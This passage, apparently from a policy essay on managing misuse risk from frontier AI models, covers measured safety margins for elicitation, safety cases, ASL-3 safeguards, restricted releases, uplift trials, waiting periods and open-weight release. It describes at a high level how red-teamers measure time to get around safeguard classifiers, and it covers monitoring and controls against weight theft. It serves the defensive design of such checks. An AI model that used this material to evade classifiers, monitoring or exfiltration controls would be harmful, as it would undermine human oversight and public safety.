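Measured slopes run from almost nothing on medical questions to about 6 points per doubling in reverse engineering, so the developer can't safely borrow a figure from another test and has to measure the slope on its own tasks. A test with few tasks gives an imprecise estimate. Suppose the testers run 100 tasks with their full token budget and another 100 with 1/32 of it, and the model scores 35 and 15 per cent. The budgets are five doublings apart, so the slope is 4 points per doubling and the adjusted score is 48 per cent. The model seems to pass, but the 95 per cent interval around that score runs from about 32 to 65 per cent. Running four times as many tasks would halve the interval's width, but the threshold would still be inside it.

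The allowance s is even harder to set because a new scaffold can raise a score suddenly. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on speeding up low-level code, an experimental scaffold scored more than twice as high as the standard one. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the model's system card, reports the result as a 427-fold speed-up, well above a threshold of 300. The standard scaffold therefore scored below 214. A developer who had tried only that scaffold would have needed to allow for an improvement of at least 40 per cent to see that the model could reach 300. The task concerned AI research, not misuse, but attackers can also build better scaffolds.

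Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, allowed for later effort in its definition of a dangerous model. It counted a model as having reached the next level if further training, tools and prompting could take it there for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the rule would cover attackers with up to $1 million, the computing budget of Magic's undergraduate, but not one of RAND's OC4 operations, with $10 million.

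Anthropic dropped the same policy's sixfold buffer in October 2024. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead of a measured buffer. It thought this posed little risk while abilities improved smoothly as models grew, but expected it might need proper measurements later.

The objection that developers set margins by guesswork is largely correct. But leaving out the margin is also a guess, because it assumes that attackers gain nothing from extra effort. In practice, a margin large enough to cover the uncertainty also affects many harmless models. With a 30-point margin, the developer in the example would have to treat any model that scored above 20 per cent as dangerous.

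### Naming the attacker in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which stresses that engineers maintain such a case from the start of development until they retire the system. For AI, the main historical model of an inability case is the 2024 cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. It breaks one broad claim into narrower ones until testers can support each with evidence:

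1. Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model gives no dangerous help with known kinds of attack, and the developer will notice and deal with new kinds.
3. For each combination of attacker, method and target, the model cannot raise the attacker to the next level of skill.
4. On suitable proxy tasks, the model scores below the level that would indicate such a rise.
5. The testers drew out as much of the model's ability as this threat model requires.

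For the last claim, the developer must argue that its testers match the attacker. For the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep revising prompts, tools and training until the remaining failures seem to reflect the model's real limits and more work brings little improvement. They also want testers to follow public leaderboards for new techniques, and independent reviewers to read the records of individual runs.

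The template lists reasons why each claim might fail. For example, some people who improve a model's performance have reasons to keep their methods secret, and states may have private data for fine-tuning. For both problems, Goemans and colleagues suggest "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds", but they don't specify how conservative. A written case therefore still needs a safety margin, but it adds a specific claim about a specific attacker, which an outsider can dispute.

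The claim about new kinds of attack depends on the developer watching for them after release, revising the case when circumstances change, and being able to take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could come faster than the developer can respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

Later work shows how much confidence such a case can support. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, took a fragment of the template with seven components and asked how sure a developer must be of each to be 95 per cent sure of the whole. If the components are independent and all of them have to hold, the answer is about 99.3 per cent, since

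0.993^7 ≈ 0.95

With 95 per cent confidence in each component, confidence in the whole falls to 70 per cent. Confidence of 99.3 per cent that testers matched an unknown attacker seems very unlikely to be justified. The paper notes that several different arguments for the same claim might help, because the claim could still hold if one of them failed.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes the attacker's time in the risk calculation. The developer first estimates the risk without its AI assistant, based on how long it takes a novice to cause harm and how many novices would be willing to spend that long. Red-teamers then measure how long it takes to find ways around the safeguards, and the developer uses this to estimate the risk with the assistant available. The difference between the two estimates is the risk that the release adds. This method can account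 for patient attackers, but the developer still has to guess how many there are.

Safety cases take time to write and read, and there is little time before a release. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that time pressure and AI-written documents could produce cases that nobody at the company really understands. They propose that whoever approves the release should also show that they can explain the case, predict the effects of changes, and challenge it. They have devised tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone. The worry is realistic, since Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the tests of that same model and analyse the results.

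Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now asks developers to make a "strong argument", which is close to a safety case. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and would prefer third parties to judge. The policy separates these industry-wide recommendations from the company's own plans because Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

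### Treating a threshold as reached

When testers can't show that a model is safely below a threshold, a developer can act as if the model had crossed it. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says that the company applied the ASL-3 protections without having established whether Opus 4 needed them. It could later remove them if further tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold.

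The protections included classifiers, separate models that check inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of content about weapons. Anthropic added monitoring to catch people who got past the classifiers, and more than 100 security controls against theft. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. A large model's weights take up so much data that this limit gives security staff time to notice someone copying them.

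This approach suits a developer who doesn't know how strong attackers will be, because the decision no longer needs an exact value for C(r_A). Let p be the probability that the model is past the threshold, D the expected damage that the protections would prevent if it is, and C their cost. The protections are worth having if

p × D > C

If protections cost $20 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of expected damage by a dangerous model, they are worthwhile whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 2 per cent. If holding the model back would prevent the same damage but cost $500 million in lost benefits, that probability would need to be above 50 per cent. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two thresholds helps explain why developers who can't rule out a danger tend to add protections and release the model anyway.

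Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers need additional computing power and may occasionally block legitimate questions. A vaccine researcher, for example, may ask much the same questions as somebody developing a weapon. Anthropic now exempts some trusted users, which helps established laboratories, but a student or an independent researcher may find it harder to qualify.

The approach still needs an argument that the model is not capable enough to give dangerous help to state weapons programmes, because ASL-3 was not meant to stop states. By February 2026, when it released Opus 4.6, Anthropic was warning that it might soon be difficult or impossible to clearly rule out that a model had reached the threshold for helping such programmes.

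Anthropic nevertheless judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold. In an uplift trial with experts, the model helped slightly less than its predecessor and made critical errors that left the protocols unworkable. But the company admitted that the result was less clear than it would have liked. Restrictions on access to information had limited its understanding of the threat actors and the abilities they would need. Anthropic therefore did not know enough about r_A to say how closely its testers had matched it.

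Anthropic was more cautious about the threshold for automating AI research. It prepared the kind of sabotage risk report that its policy required only above that threshold, rather than rely on assessments it called difficult and subjective. Writing a report takes much less work than defending a model against states, which may explain why Anthropic treated the two cases differently.

### Releasing the model to fewer people

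Restricting release reduces the number of potential attackers. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and gave outside access only to selected partners, through the Project Glasswing programme. Four months later, the public still could not use the model. Zhang cites this as an example of a company withholding a model over cybersecurity concerns.

A developer that restricts release to a few dozen partners can check their identities more thoroughly than it could check those of millions of users. Restriction also gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. But anyone who steals the weights avoids the restriction entirely. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes the related point that testing a model before release does little about theft and nothing about misuse by employees who are already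 using it.

Restrictions became more common during 2026. The US government delayed Claude Fable with export controls and restricted the public release of GPT-5.6. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development.

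*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes the fullest case against such delays. It argues that withholding models from the public while the company keeps using them internally widens the gap between what the developer has and what everyone else knows about. Fewer outside researchers can study the model, fewer defenders can use it, and power becomes more concentrated. The essay tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, and that developers shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

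The essay is less critical of delay when it considers misuse alone. It judges delay to be good for reducing misuse in the near term, unclear over the next one to five years, and probably bad after that, because a sudden jump in what the public can use may catch society unprepared. It also argues that biological weapons may favour the attacker more than hacking does, but that a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hurting defenders much, whereas defenders against hacking need many of the same abilities as attackers. This is a good reason to restrict particular uses of a model in biology before restricting the whole model. For hacking, giving defenders early access makes more sense, provided that the head start ends at some point.

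### Running trials on a regular schedule

In the METR article, Righetti suggests running the regular trials perhaps twice a year at first, alongside quick tests of each model. Each trial would show how far the quick tests can be trusted. If models that score well on written questions hardly help people in a laboratory, developers can worry less about the next high score, but once such models start to help a lot, a similar score on a later model is a serious warning.

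A model's safeguards might be too weak for a few months before a trial reveals it. Righetti thinks this may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in that time, but not if the stakes are too high, the wait for the next trial is too long, or the developer cannot undo the release.

Trial results could arrive long after a model's release. If a trial starts every 26 weeks, lasts eight weeks and needs another four for analysis, results take 12 weeks for a model released just before a trial and 38 weeks for a model released just after a trial has started. The average wait is 25 weeks. A group as persistent as the hackers who targeted Vietnamese infrastructure could finish most of its work before the results came out. Righetti suggests that when developers need constant evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial and recruit new participants as new models appear.

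Two trials a year at the price of Active Site's would cost $3.8 million. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool the money or government institutes could run the trials.

A worrying result is useful only if the developer already has safeguards it can tighten. Filters for weapons content probably took teams of engineers months to build, so Righetti wants companies to develop them before a trial shows that they are necessary. Using them early also lets developers find and reduce the mistakes that annoy legitimate scientists. Companies should decide beforehand which results would make them act, because otherwise a company with a popular product could always find a reason to wait for the next trial.

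### Waiting before use

A minimum waiting period gives everyone time that competition would otherwise take away. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. This limit applies to internal use, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) explains that it is meant to slow AI self-improvement. It doesn't guarantee outside testers two more weeks to look for misuse before a public release.

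Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. He said the company might lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to The Straits Times, the company used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

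A similar wait before public release would replace some of the guesswork in a safety margin with measurement. In the earlier example, the testers had three weeks and had to guess what attackers would gain from 3.3 further doublings of effort, which is about 20 points at 6 points per doubling.

| Time for testers | Attackers' lead after 30 weeks | Points left to guess |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 3.3 doublings | 20 |
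| 5 weeks (14 days more) | 2.6 doublings | 16 |
| 13 weeks (about 90 days) | 1.2 doublings | 7 |

Fourteen extra days would help a little, and 90 days would help a lot, but only if testers had access throughout and enough staff to use it. The more useful a model is, the more is lost by delaying it, and a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. That argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models, but it is also a good reason to make waiting periods apply to everyone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits, risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

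### Why open-weight release defeats most of this

Most of these responses rely on the developer being able to change its mind. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, it can't.

| Response | What changes for an open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Safety margin | Has to cover every later technique, because the developer can't revise the decision |
| Safety case | Has no working emergency plan, since nobody can take all the copies offline |
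| Treating a threshold as reached | External filters and account bans don't work, so the main option is not to publish the weights |
| Restricted release | Ends for good when the weights become public |
| Regular trials | Can warn about the next model but can't tighten this one |
| Waiting period | Still works, but only before publication |

Goemans and colleagues accept that a safety case for an open model needs more foresight. The developer can no longer set h_A in the margin formula at thirty weeks and review the estimate later. It has to consider anyone who might use the model for as long as copies exist, with whatever scaffolds and cheap computing power they have at the time. At 6 points per doubling, a tenfold rise in attacker effort uses up another 20 points of margin.

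Open-weight models also limit what developers of closed models can achieve by restricting access. Zhang cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-weight models lag behind the best closed models by six months to a year. If that is still roughly right, restricting a hosted model gives defenders about that long before attackers can download something similar. Zhang adds that government bodies recognise limits on publishing frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to impose them.

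A developer who intends to publish weights could offer the model as a hosted service first. Six months of monitored use would show which techniques ordinary users and attackers discover, and could leave time for a trial with human participants. The developer could then run a malicious fine-tuning test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, using the best methods found in those months, before deciding whether to publish. Researchers and small companies who need the weights would have to wait, and in six months a competitor might publish a similar model without any of these tests.
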